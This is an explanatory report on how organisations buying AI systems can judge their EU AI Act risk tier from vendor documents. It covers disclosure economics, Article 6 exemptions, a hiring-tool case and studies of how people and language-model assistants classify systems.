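# Self-assessing the risk tier of a bought AI system from the vendor's own documentation

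## Risk tiers, vendor documents and the information gap

Organisations often buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems instead of building them. Several laws and policy frameworks sort AI systems by risk and attach heavier duties to the riskier ones. In many cases the buyer decides which category a system falls into, or accepts the seller's decision, with little information beyond what the seller wrote.

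The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, in effect sorts AI systems into four risk tiers. According to *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of practitioners classifying systems under the Act, article 5 prohibits certain practices, article 6 defines high-risk systems, and article 50 imposes transparency duties on others, such as chatbots. The fourth tier covers the remaining systems, which carry almost no duties. The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), leaves organisations to set their own risk levels.

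High-risk systems are the most heavily regulated systems that the Act permits. Their sellers must manage risks, write technical documentation and demonstrate compliance before sale. Their users must follow the seller's instructions and assign people to oversee the system. For systems below that tier, *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a guide for companies, lists no duty to register or to produce technical documentation. So, with some exceptions, a system wrongly placed below the high-risk tier does not need the paperwork that might have revealed the mistake.

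The vendor is the company that develops or supplies an AI system (the "provider" in the AI Act and the "developer" in Colorado's law). The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, and in most of what follows it is also the buyer. A firm that licenses a document-sorting service is a deployer. *Responsible AI in Business* counts the same firm as a provider if it builds a tool around an open model such as Meta's Llama and offers the tool under its own name. A downstream provider is a company that builds its own AI system on another company's model, so it is both a vendor and a customer of the model maker. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that a deployer can also take on the provider's duties after the sale, if it changes the system's intended purpose (the use the vendor states for it) in a way that makes the system high-risk.

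### What the buyer receives

Vendor documentation covers everything the vendor writes about its system, from contract annexes to brochures. The AI Act's instructions for use are the most formal item a deployer gets. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines them as the provider's information about, in particular, the system's intended purpose and proper use. Vendors write them for the use they have in mind, so a buyer with a different use learns less from them.

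The instructions for use are one part of a much longer file, the technical documentation. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act's list of the file's contents into questions for vendors. The questions cover the system's general logic, the assumptions about context that guided the design, and any pretrained components from third parties. Vendors write the file for regulators and outside assessors, and buyers ordinarily see only the instructions or a summary.

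A model card is a short standard document on a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. The model's developer writes it, and if the vendor is a downstream provider, that developer may have no contract with the buyer. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Over 90% covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. Only about 60% named unsuitable uses, and developers often mentioned limitations, bias and safety tests without describing them in depth. Some companies publish broader "system cards", but *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) found that most of these still concentrate on the model and omit the parts around it, such as access controls, logging and rate limits. Each company also picks its own headings and metrics, which makes it very hard to compare vendors.

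Large model makers have become less transparent, by one measure. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 of them and found that the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. The team had revised its indicators and added new companies, which may explain part of the drop. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, which matters to anyone reading the scores.

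The evidence on vendors' answers to a buyer's own questionnaire is unusually direct. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studied the AI FactSheet, 23 open questions that the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, puts to vendors. The study scored 39 completed FactSheets from 1 to 3 on several dimensions and included interviews with 19 vendors and officials. Vendors did best on intended use and its limits, where 16 of the 39 FactSheets got full marks. On training data, 22 got the lowest mark, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Answers on performance were little better, as 21 FactSheets contained no results, and 18 of those named a metric without giving a number.

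Vendors are least guarded in their sales material, which is also the source most likely to dwell on benefits. They do this in other documents too. When the FactSheet asked how well its system performed, one vendor cited a 70 to 90 percent cut in report-writing time. Test reports are scarcer. Vendors that did quote scores to the GovAI Coalition usually described the test data only as "internal" or "proprietary".

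### Tier, compliance and safety in one setting

Buyers tend to treat three questions as one: which tier the system is in, whether it meets that tier's requirements, and whether it is safe where they plan to use it. Suppose an employer buys a tool that ranks job applicants. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so an accurate paragraph about what the tool does may be enough to settle the tier. It is harder to tell whether the tool meets the requirements, because the employer would need to know how the vendor tested it, on what data, and how it handles known risks. Safety depends a good deal on this employer's applicants, the languages they write in, and whether its recruiters ever overrule the ranking. The vendor has not seen these conditions, so its documents cannot describe them.

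The law partly separates a system's risk tier from how well that system works. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the tiers as resting on an abstract assessment of kinds of use, which the EU legislator and the Commission made in advance, while providers and deployers make some concrete assessments themselves. A chatbot that answers residents' questions about permit deadlines can be correctly placed in a low tier and still give them the wrong date.

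Kuehnert and colleagues' scores fit this division rather well. Vendors are clearest about intended use, which is most of what the tier question needs, and vaguest about data and testing, on which the other two questions depend. But vendors' documents are weaker evidence for the tier than these scores suggest, because the tier depends on what deployers will actually do with a system, and only the buyer knows that. The vendor also has a financial interest in the answer, which it does not have when it lists supported file formats.

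### Who judges, and on what evidence

Self-assessment means that a vendor or deployer judges for itself which tier a system falls in or whether it meets a rule, with no outside check beforehand. A buyer can also check the vendor's account, for instance by piloting the system on its own cases, or an outside body can assess the system. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment to show that it meets the legal requirements. Vendors do this themselves for most of the listed uses, but for some systems a notified body does it, which is a private organisation authorised by an EU country to carry out these assessments.

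Even a notified body leaves much of the problem unsolved. It checks whether systems meet the requirements, and it normally sees only those whose vendors have already accepted the high-risk label, because a vendor that wrongly calls its product low-risk never applies.

The source of the evidence also matters more than who signs the judgement. An independent check supplies evidence that does not come from the vendor, such as a local test or an outside audit. A buyer can include one in a self-assessment, while an outsider's review may lack one. For example, Kuehnert and colleagues report that the GovAI Coalition's review of FactSheets focuses mainly on whether vendors have completed them and much less on whether the answers are accurate.

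### Akerlof's used cars

Economists call the underlying problem information asymmetry, which means that one party to a deal knows more about the product than the other. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) illustrates it with used cars. An owner learns over time whether a car is good or a "lemon", but a buyer can't tell. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, so owners of good cars keep them and the average car on offer gets worse.

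In his numerical example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At any price *p*, owners sell only cars of quality below *p*, so the average car for sale has quality *p*/2. That car is worth 1.5 × *p*/2 to a buyer, or three quarters of the asking price. As a result, nobody buys at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

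The same argument, applied to risk tiers, suggests that honest labelling costs money. A vendor that admits its product is high-risk pays for documentation and a conformity assessment, while a rival that labels a similar product "not high-risk" avoids both. If buyers cannot tell which label is right, the honest vendor gains nothing from the extra spending. Akerlof made the same point about dishonesty in general, whose cost includes the legitimate business it drives out. His remedies were guarantees, brand names and licensing. Brand names work because disappointed customers can stop buying, but they have to discover the problem first. Buyers of a bad car find out when it breaks down, whereas an AI system in the wrong tier may run for years without anyone noticing.

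Real people may not retreat from a bad market as Akerlof's buyers do. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had participants make decisions over ten rounds, in each of which they could use one of ten AI systems, some of them lemons. Without information about quality, participants used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common. Showing them each system's accuracy, though not the quality of its data, improved their choices considerably, but the gain shrank as lemons came to dominate. The tasks, such as judging whether hotel reviews were fake, are very different from procurement, but the result suggests that buyers may keep buying in a market full of poor systems.

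### Why silence does not give the vendor away

Two papers from 1981 reach a more optimistic conclusion. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxed apples who may say as little as he likes but may not lie. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples. If the seller says nothing, a rational buyer assumes the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". If he says "at least six", there must be exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". Every seller except the one with the empty box does better by speaking, so the truth comes out without any disclosure law.

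Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version. A salesman knows several facts about a product and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by revealing everything relevant to the purchase.

If this held for AI, a blank space under "performance results" would be damning, and vendors with decent results would rush to fill it. More than half of the 39 FactSheets had no results. The theorem needs several conditions, and most of them fail at least in part:

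- Someone can verify the statements, and the law or the market punishes lies. Grossman's contrast is between a diamond's weight, which anyone can check, and a doctor's claim to be the best in the world. "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", from one FactSheet, belongs with the doctor. Statements of purpose do better, because a buyer can usually see whether a tool ranks people.
- Disclosure costs next to nothing. Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that whatever they write to a government may reach competitors through public records requests, and one said of its methods "that's our edge". *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which examines vendor-controlled early warning systems, adds that vendors invoke trade secrets to shield training data and decision logic.
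- The seller knows the quality. Vendors who build on another company's model often can't see its training data, so their silence may only mean that they don't know. A buyer who assumes the worst will then misjudge some good products.
- Buyers notice what is missing, hold it against the seller and can absorb all that they are told. *Fairness Theatre* notes that public purchasers often lack the capacity to evaluate systems. One official in the FactSheet study wanted to know only whether a product solved the problem: "I don't care about the programming".

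Milgrom showed that if a buyer can take in only some of the facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A vendor choosing which benchmarks to put in a two-page summary is in much the same position.

Grossman also considered products whose quality is too costly to describe or verify. The lemons problem returns for these products unless sellers offer a warranty against an event that both sides can observe, such as a breakdown. Similarly, an AI vendor could promise in the contract to bear the costs if an authority later reclassifies the system's risk tier. By Grossman's reasoning, a refusal to make this promise would itself be informative. But the promise has force only if an authority ever reviews the system, and Grossman's basic model assumes that the buyer's conduct does not change the odds of the bad event. Deployers can greatly change the odds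 of reclassification by putting a system to a new use.

### One hundred systems

An invented example shows how far a buyer can trust a vendor's risk label when disclosure fails. Of 100 systems, 25 are high-risk. Vendors label 40% of those 25 "not high-risk" and label all the other systems correctly.

| | Vendor says "high-risk" | Vendor says "not high-risk" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really high-risk | 15 | 10 | 25 |
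| Really not high-risk | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Vendors label the 85 systems in the middle column "not high-risk", but 10 of them are high-risk. The label is therefore wrong about 12% of the time, but it is still informative because the chance that a system is high-risk is 25% without it.

Suppose the buyer rereads the papers or pays a consultant to read them. If the error is in the vendor's description of the system, the second reader sees the same description and passes all 85 systems again, so the chance that any given one is mislabelled stays at 12%. Rereading does help when the vendor described the system honestly and only misread the law. An independent check that catches 80% of the errors and raises no false alarms would find 8 of the 10 mislabelled systems. That would leave 77 that still look low-risk, 2 of them wrongly, so the chance would drop to 2 in 77, or about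 3%.

False alarms increase the workload more than they weaken the protection. If the check also wrongly flags a tenth of the 75 harmless systems, the remaining chance of a wrong tier is still about 3%, but nearly half of the flags are mistaken and someone has to review them.

The type of system being bought matters more. If only 5 in 100 systems are high-risk and vendors err at the same rate, an unchecked "not high-risk" label is wrong about 2% of the time, and an organisation buying scheduling and transcription software might reasonably accept the label without checking it. If 60 in 100 are high-risk, as could be true of tools for hiring or credit decisions, the same label is wrong 37.5% of the time (24 in 64), and roughly one in nine of the systems that pass the 80% check is still in the wrong tier.

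## The EU AI Act: the vendor's stated purpose sets the tier

Under the AI Act, vendors label their own products, as they did in the example of the 100 systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the vendor is responsible for judging whether its system is meant for a high-risk use. National market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that enforce product rules, supervise that judgement. The deployer neither makes nor approves it.

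An AI system's risk tier depends on its intended purpose, a concept the EU took from its medical device law. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a law firm's copy of the Act with the July 2026 changes marked. In it, Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The evidence for that use is the vendor's own instructions, "promotional or sales materials and statements", and technical documentation.

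Two copies of the same software can therefore fall into different tiers. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that assesses companies' creditworthiness from their balance sheets. It is not high-risk as long as the vendor does not intend it for individuals' personal finances. If the vendor sells it for scoring private borrowers, that purpose is on the list of high-risk uses.

### The steps of Article 6

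A system can enter the high-risk tier by two routes. The first, Article 6(1), applies when an AI system is a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. Software in a medical device can qualify.

The 2026 amendments narrowed this route. An AI function that only serves convenience, service efficiency or performance optimisation does not count as a safety component. According to the recitals (explanatory paragraphs) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a component's safety function depends on the purpose the vendor determines. Under the new Article 6(1b), however, a system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. This is one of the few points in Article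 6 where a fact about the system outweighs the vendor's description of it.

Most office software does not meet the conditions in Article 6(1), so it is high-risk only if its intended purpose is one of the uses in Annex III, under Article 6(2). The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed within each area count. Under employment, these include placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission excludes tools that flag discriminatory wording in job adverts or help jobseekers adapt a CV to a vacancy.

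A vendor's assurance that a person always makes the final decision is irrelevant at this step. The Commission calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant", and a human reviewer does not change that purpose. Human oversight is also a duty for high-risk systems, so it cannot be a reason for staying out of that tier.

Article 6(3) then lets some listed systems out again. A vendor may treat a listed system as not high-risk if it intends the system for at least one of four kinds of task. The European Commission gives examples of where each one stops:

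- A narrow procedural task. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for qualifies. Scoring applications does not, and neither does marking documents "useful" or "less useful" for the person who decides.
- Improving the result of something a person has already finished. Software may flag contradictions in a completed decision, but it may not produce a substantially different one.
- Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. A benefits office may check its officials' completed eligibility decisions for consistency, provided a person properly reviews whatever the software flags before anyone changes a decision.
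- Preparing for an assessment. Software may show a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions, but it may not recommend an outcome in the case.

Meeting one condition is enough for an exemption, and the vendor does not have to prove separately that the system is harmless. But the Commission reads the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also counts several modules as one system if together they influence a decision about a person, even if one of them would be exempt alone. The same goes for AI agents that work together.

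No exemption applies to a listed system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or likely performance at work. Grouping people by age or height need not be profiling, since it may involve no prediction or judgment about them.

A vendor's brochure could truthfully present two of the Commission's examples as consistency checks for recruitment, though only one is high-risk. The first audits past hiring decisions for bias, using anonymised data, and is exempt. The second looks for departures from past hiring patterns and is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters who held the interviews by evaluating their personal characteristics.

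### Vague wording and bare exclusions

If the tier depends on what vendors write, a vendor could lower it by writing less about a system's uses. The European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, are meant to prevent this for systems with many uses, such as general chat assistants. Under the draft, if a vendor's documents and advertising present a system as suitable for all sorts of contexts and do not consistently limit its use, its intended purpose includes high-risk uses, particularly feasible and foreseeable ones. Describing a system as "a flexible assistant for every team" could therefore make it high-risk.

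A vendor's terms of service cannot keep a system out of the high-risk tier by banning high-risk uses if the vendor's examples or product positioning promote those uses. On the Commission's reading, a system is high-risk if the terms forbid recruitment but the vendor's website carries a customer story about a personnel team that ranks CVs with the product. The vendor still chooses the purpose, but it must state that purpose consistently. A buyer is well placed to check this because it has the contract and the brochure, and its staff attended the demonstration.

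The rule may help buyers less than it appears to, though. Vendors of general assistants will probably copy the same exclusion into every document, which takes almost no effort. An employer that then uses the assistant to rank applicants has changed the assistant's purpose and takes on the vendor's duties.

The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national authorities are expected to follow them, and Secure Privacy, a compliance company, writes that any classification that contradicts them needs a file explaining the reasons for it. Article 6(5) gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue the guidelines, so even the draft was more than three months late. According to Secure Privacy, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the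 end of the year. It had not appeared by early December 2026.

### Later dates and a shorter register entry

The same regulation that trimmed Article 6(1) also postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was the lack of technical standards that vendors could follow. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

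Until those dates, a vendor's label refers to rules that do not yet apply. For some products, the label will mean little even afterwards. The European Union regulation confirms a grace period for any type and model of system that was lawfully on the market before a cut-off date, as long as its design stays unchanged. A company could buy a hiring tool that everyone agrees is high-risk and have no right to the documentation. Vendors and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of the grace period.

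Under Article 49(2), a vendor that claims an Article 6(3) exemption must register the system in an EU database. The amending regulation keeps this requirement but reduces the information required. Its recitals describe registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

The vendor must still document its assessment before the sale. The European Commission expects the assessment to state the intended purpose, explain why the use is on the list, name the exemption and justify it, and explain why the system does no profiling. The Act obliges the vendor to show this document only to the authorities, but a sceptical buyer can ask for a copy. Sending one takes little effort because the document must already exist, so a refusal should worry the buyer more than a blank answer in a questionnaire.

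### What the buyer still has to decide

A buyer has to decide whether to believe the vendor's classification. The European Commission encourages deployers to look up claimed exemptions in the EU database, but an entry shows only that the vendor has claimed one. A missing entry is harder to interpret. A vendor that considers its product outside Annex III altogether has no assessment to write and nothing to register, so if it is wrong, it leaves less trace than a vendor that wrongly claims an exemption. Article 26(8) forbids public authorities to use a high-risk system that is missing from the database, but they can apply this rule only once they know that the system is high-risk.

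The buyer also has to compare the vendor's stated purpose with its own plans, because under Article 25(1) it can take on the vendor's duties if it changes that purpose. The same can happen if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. A buyer can change the purpose without any programming. For example, a bank that buys the company credit tool and uses it to assess private customers has probably taken on the vendor's duties.

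The bank could hardly meet those duties without the original vendor. As amended in 2026, Article 25(2) obliges that vendor to hand over technical documentation, report known failures and give access for testing. The obligation disappears if the vendor "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A well-written exclusion can therefore leave the buyer with all of the duties and no claim on the company that holds the evidence. (Articles 25(4) and 53 deal with what a vendor can get from its own suppliers.)

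If the vendor's sales staff recommended the tool for private customers in their presentation, that use was arguably part of the intended purpose from the start, so the bank did not change it. Deployers therefore have good reason to keep brochures and meeting notes.

When the vendor accepts that its system is high-risk, the buyer gets much better documents. Article 13 requires instructions for use that give the intended purpose, the level of accuracy and how the vendor measured it, and the foreseeable circumstances in which the system may cause harm. Where appropriate, the instructions must also include the system's performance for particular groups of people.

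Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the vendor's instructions, use them to monitor the system, and appoint people to oversee it. The deployer must also make sure that any input data under its control are relevant and representative, keep logs for at least six months, and tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them. Employers must inform workers' representatives as well. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used correctly, it must suspend use of the system and inform the vendor or distributor and the authority.

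Some deployers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. Article 27 requires this of public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. It does not require it of an ordinary private employer with a hiring tool. The assessment describes how the deployer will use the system, whom it will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. The deployer then notifies the authority of the results.

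Much of this only the deployer can know. For the possible harms, however, Article 27 refers the deployer to the vendor's Article 13 information, and in similar cases the deployer may rely on an impact assessment the vendor has done. The 2026 amendments also let deployers cross-refer to their data protection assessments, and they call for the Commission's AI Office to produce a questionnaire. A hurried public body could fill in the section on harms almost entirely from the vendor's account of them.

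All of these duties depend on the system being labeled high-risk. When a vendor properly claims an exemption, the high-risk duties, including the impact assessment, no longer apply to the deployer either.

### A tool that "organises applications for human review"

Suppose a vendor offers an employer a hiring tool that "organises applications for human review" and says it is exempt. Annex III lists handling job applications in order to select people, so the tool is high-risk unless an exemption applies. Human review alone does not make a tool exempt, so the tier depends on what "organises" means.

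A European Commission draft classes one recruitment tool as exempt and another as high-risk. The exempt tool extracts information from CVs into a database that recruiters can search. The draft calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the clause on preparatory tasks, an error that the final version may correct. The high-risk tool compares candidates with the job description and produces scores, a "top 5" or categories such as "high fit" and "low fit". Recruiters can override it but rely mainly on its rankings.

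Another example falls between the two. Recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience, and the tool searches job sites and the agency's own CV databases and generates a shortlist. The Commission counts it as high-risk, yet a searchable database also returns the CVs that match what a recruiter typed. The difference seems to be how much of the selecting the software does. That is a matter of degree, and "organises" could describe any amount of it.

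The facts that decide the tier are not equally visible to the employer:

| Fact about the tool | Effect on the tier | Can the buyer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| It handles job applications | On the Annex III list | Yes, from the description |
| It only converts files and stores them by vacancy | Points to an exemption | Mostly, in a trial |
| It shows scores, rankings or "fit" labels | High-risk | Yes, in a demonstration |
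| It orders search results by an undisclosed estimate of suitability | High-risk, and probably profiling | Only by testing |
| It infers traits such as reliability from CVs | Profiling, so always high-risk | Only if the traits appear on screen |
| It passes its output to a separate ranking tool | High-risk if the two together influence decisions | Yes, often better than the vendor |
| Sales staff present it as a way to find the best candidates | Evidence of a high-risk purpose | Yes, if someone kept a record |

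The vendor's documents are least helpful in the fourth and fifth rows, on hidden ordering and inferred traits. To test for hidden ordering, the employer could upload thirty invented CVs for one vacancy and repeat the same search several times, changing one CV detail each time, such as a gap in employment. If a candidate moves down the list and neither the date nor the search terms explain it, the tool is probably evaluating candidates. The test cannot prove that there is no hidden ranking, since the vendor may switch on a new feature in the next update.

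The sixth row, on linked tools, concerns the employer's own choices. Preparatory software linked to a high-risk system keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not supply outputs that materially influence individual decisions. An employer that connects an exempt CV database to another company's ranking tool may lose the exemption, and neither vendor's documentation has to mention that risk.

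The answer matters most to the applicants. If the tool is high-risk, the employer must tell them about it and oversee it, and the vendor must have tested it. If it is exempt, the AI Act imposes none of these duties, although the European Commission notes that data protection law may still impose its own.

### How authorities can overrule a vendor

Article 80 lets a market surveillance authority evaluate a system's classification and require the vendor to bring the system into line with the high-risk rules. The European Commission explains that the authority can also impose penalties under Article 99 if it finds that the vendor misclassified the system to avoid those rules. This condition about motive weakens the deterrent, because an honest vendor and an evasive one could both choose the word "organises", and an authority would need more than the brochure to tell them apart. A vendor that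 made an honest mistake may face little more than the compliance work it had put off.

Authorities also have to find the systems first. They can go through the register of claimed exemptions and request the assessment for any entry, but the register does not list tools that vendors place outside Annex III.

Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office has exclusive competence, with some exceptions, over systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group develops both. National authorities still supervise deployers outside that group. If an employer buys a hiring assistant from a large model maker, the AI Office might examine the vendor's label while a national authority examines how the employer uses the tool.

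### Should the vendor decide?

There are good reasons for leaving the decision to the vendor. It knows whether the search results are based on a hidden score, and most buyers do not. The EU also wants a uniform classification in all member states, and a hundred employers judging the same software would come to different answers. Even more important, the vendor must meet the high-risk requirements for design, data and testing before it puts the system on the market, so someone has to choose the tier before there is a buyer to ask.

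The vendor's wish to sell also gives it some reason to describe the product's purpose accurately. A vendor that consistently excludes recruitment from all its materials avoids the high-risk tier but has trouble selling to recruiters. This incentive works reasonably well for Article 6(2), where the question is whether a product is for hiring at all.

The vendor's stated purpose is a poor guide to whether an exemption applies. "Organises applications" appeals to the same personnel departments as "ranks applications", and a salesperson can show them the ranking feature. A vendor that claims the exemption saves the compliance costs and probably loses few customers. The law firm McCann FitzGerald remarks in its *Employment Spotlight* that many organisations have looked to Article 6(3) as an escape from the high-risk tier, though it thinks the draft guidelines leave them only limited relief.

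The buyer can't be relied on to check the vendor's label either. An employer that accepts a "not high-risk" label avoids the duties to monitor the tool, keep logs and inform applicants, so it has reasons not to look closely. The buyer in Akerlof's used-car market, by contrast, wants to know whether the car is a lemon. Applicants have the most to gain from the correct tier, but they never see the vendor's documents.

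## What happens when people try to classify systems under the AI Act

Under Article 6, someone must decide whether a tool that "organises" job applications is really evaluating applicants. Since 2023, researchers have studied how lawyers, engineers and AI models make such decisions. People can misclassify a system because the law is unclear, they lack expertise, or they do not know enough about the system. Better vendor documents mainly help with the last of these causes, which researchers have studied least.

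### Two German surveys

The appliedAI Initiative, a Munich organisation that promotes AI in industry, published *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* in March 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act. Its staff took 106 AI systems from a public library of business applications, spread over ten departments such as marketing, purchasing and human resources. They worked from short descriptions of what problem each system addressed, how it worked and who used it. For each one, they asked whether it met the Act's definition of an AI system, whether the Act covered it, whether the Act prohibited it and, if not, whether it was high-risk.

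They judged 18% of the systems high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not classify 40%. One system looked prohibited. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk and 13 of the 14 marketing systems were low-risk, but in accounting and finance seven out of ten were unclear. These figures are out of date because they apply to draft texts and the analysis did not consider the Article 6(3) exemptions.

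A related non-profit, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, repeated the exercise on the final Act. Its *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* covers 2,451 uses of AI from 628 German AI start-ups. A language model with web search first collected the uses from public websites and product material. Five language models from different companies then classified each use separately, following a prompt written by the institute's lawyers and AI experts, and the most common answer became the label. Two human reviewers independently checked each label, discussed any disagreements and replaced labels they thought were wrong.

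The institute could not classify 69 of the start-ups. Of the other 559, it found 25.4% high-risk, 26.3% subject to transparency duties and 48.3% low-risk. It contrasts the high-risk share with the European Commission's 2021 estimate that 5 to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The two figures are hard to compare because the institute labelled each start-up by its riskiest use, and the average start-up had about four uses. It also left out the Article 6(3) exemptions for lack of guidance, so some of the 142 high-risk start-ups may qualify for one.

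The institute reports that the five models' vote was 89.6% accurate. It measured accuracy against the reviewers' final labels, but the reviewers had already seen the models' output, so the figure partly measures how often they accepted the models' suggestions. The reviewers overruled 55 of the 197 high-risk labels, moving 49 of those start-ups down to low-risk, and found no high-risk start-up that the models had missed. But both the models and the reviewers relied mainly on what the companies published about themselves, so they would probably have missed a ranking feature that a company's website did not mention.

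Neither survey asked vendors how they label their own products, so neither shows how often vendors get the tier wrong. In 2023 appliedAI assumed that companies unsure of the tier would choose high-risk to be safe, but the cost of that tier makes this doubtful. The institute cites a 2021 estimate that puts the first-year cost at €216,000 to €319,000 for a company with 50 employees and one high-risk product.

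### Missing expertise

People misclassify AI systems even when the description is simple and the law gives an answer. In *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2024) tested 16 people working in AI-related fields, seven of them with a legal background. Each classified eight one-sentence cases under the 2021 draft of the Act, the first four using only the legal text and the other four using a 20-question decision tree. Half of the cases were examples the draft itself covered, such as a spam filter, and only these counted towards accuracy.

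Participants got 21 of 32 answers on the easy cases right without the tree (65.6%) and 23 of 32 right with it (71.9%). People with a legal background did better than the others, but without the tree they got 4 of their 14 easy answers wrong. One of the easy cases was software that recognises patients' emotions. With the tree, nearly half of the participants put it in the limited-risk tier instead of the high-risk one, because they thought a system meant to help patients would not seriously infringe their rights.

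Buyers would usually know less about a system than the participants in *Self-Service or Not?* did. Ronald Schnitzer, Maximilian Hoeving and Sonja Zillner recruited 78 employees of one company with more than 100,000 staff to use a web tool that turns the final text of the Act into a series of questions, with definitions and examples. Eleven employees, including product owners and developers, applied it to AI projects from their own work while at least two researchers watched. The other 67 used it alone while the software recorded their clicks.

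Among the observed employees who rated their confidence in using the tool without help, half felt confident. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. Nine of those 21 employees mentioned the question about Article 6(1), the product-safety route into the high-risk tier. Answering it requires knowing the scope and procedures of some 20 laws, and knowing the product well does not help much with that.

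Employees were more confident when they could say what the system was for, what it did and where people would use it, because the prohibited and high-risk tiers depend largely on purpose. Employees whose systems had many functions or were still under development often struggled. One of the observed projects analysed live video from trains to detect fights, a purpose that is much easier to compare with the Act's list than a phrase like "video analytics".

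Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner measured confidence and difficulty but did not compare the employees' answers with a legal answer key, so some of the confident employees may have been wrong. The researchers did notice that several people made the same mistake on the question about prohibited practices, which was about the system's intended use. They answered it by imagining how someone could misuse the system.

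The tool also offered an expert's contact details. In the questionnaire, the 67 employees rated this feature the highest, but only about 9% of them clicked on it. A buyer that relies on staff to ask for legal help when they need it may therefore hear from few of them.

### AI assistants as advisers

Companies now sell AI assistants that answer questions about the Act. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) put 110 open-ended questions to five specialist assistants (four from companies and one from a university laboratory) and three general-purpose systems. Experts wrote the criteria for a correct answer to each question, and another language model marked the answers. A person checked 50 of its decisions and agreed with all of them.

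In the basic version of the test, the assistants fully answered between 62.7% and 90.3% of the questions. A specialist product did best, but OpenAI's general model gpt-5.5, with a simple search function over the legal text, reached 89.4%. Only two of the five specialist assistants consistently beat the general-purpose ones on the overall score, which also counts citations, brevity and speed. On the questions the experts considered hard, about 31% of answers failed at least one criterion.

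One of the hard questions concerned a contractor that licenses an AI system, adapts it with local data and puts it into service under its own name. Buyers can easily end up in this position. The answers missed at least one criterion in 39 of 48 markings, and the example the study quotes left out the deployer's duties.

The test covers the Act as it stood on 1 May 2026, before the amendments. Each question includes the relevant facts, so the test measures knowledge of the law. An assistant could score 90% on it and still misclassify a product if the vendor's brochure is misleading.

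In other tests, AI models assign the tier itself, but they work from unusually informative descriptions. In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), a language model classified 138 uses of AI that it had generated, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 85% of them. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 339 scenarios, each meant to fit a particular tier. A system that looked up the relevant legal text had an F1 score of 0.87 on the prohibited scenarios and 0.85 on the high-risk ones. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

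A scenario that a model writes to fit the high-risk tier is likely to include the details that make it high-risk. A vendor that wants to stay out of the tier has a strong incentive to omit those details from its documentation. High scores on model-written scenarios therefore show that software can apply the rules to a complete description, which buyers seldom have.

### Unclear law

Hanif and colleagues also included four harder cases, but did not calculate accuracy for them because the answers were open to dispute. In one, software measures a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to make the driver continue. Some participants wanted to prohibit it, arguing that it distorts behaviour and violates human dignity. Others thought it helped drivers and employers, and called it a high-risk workplace tool.

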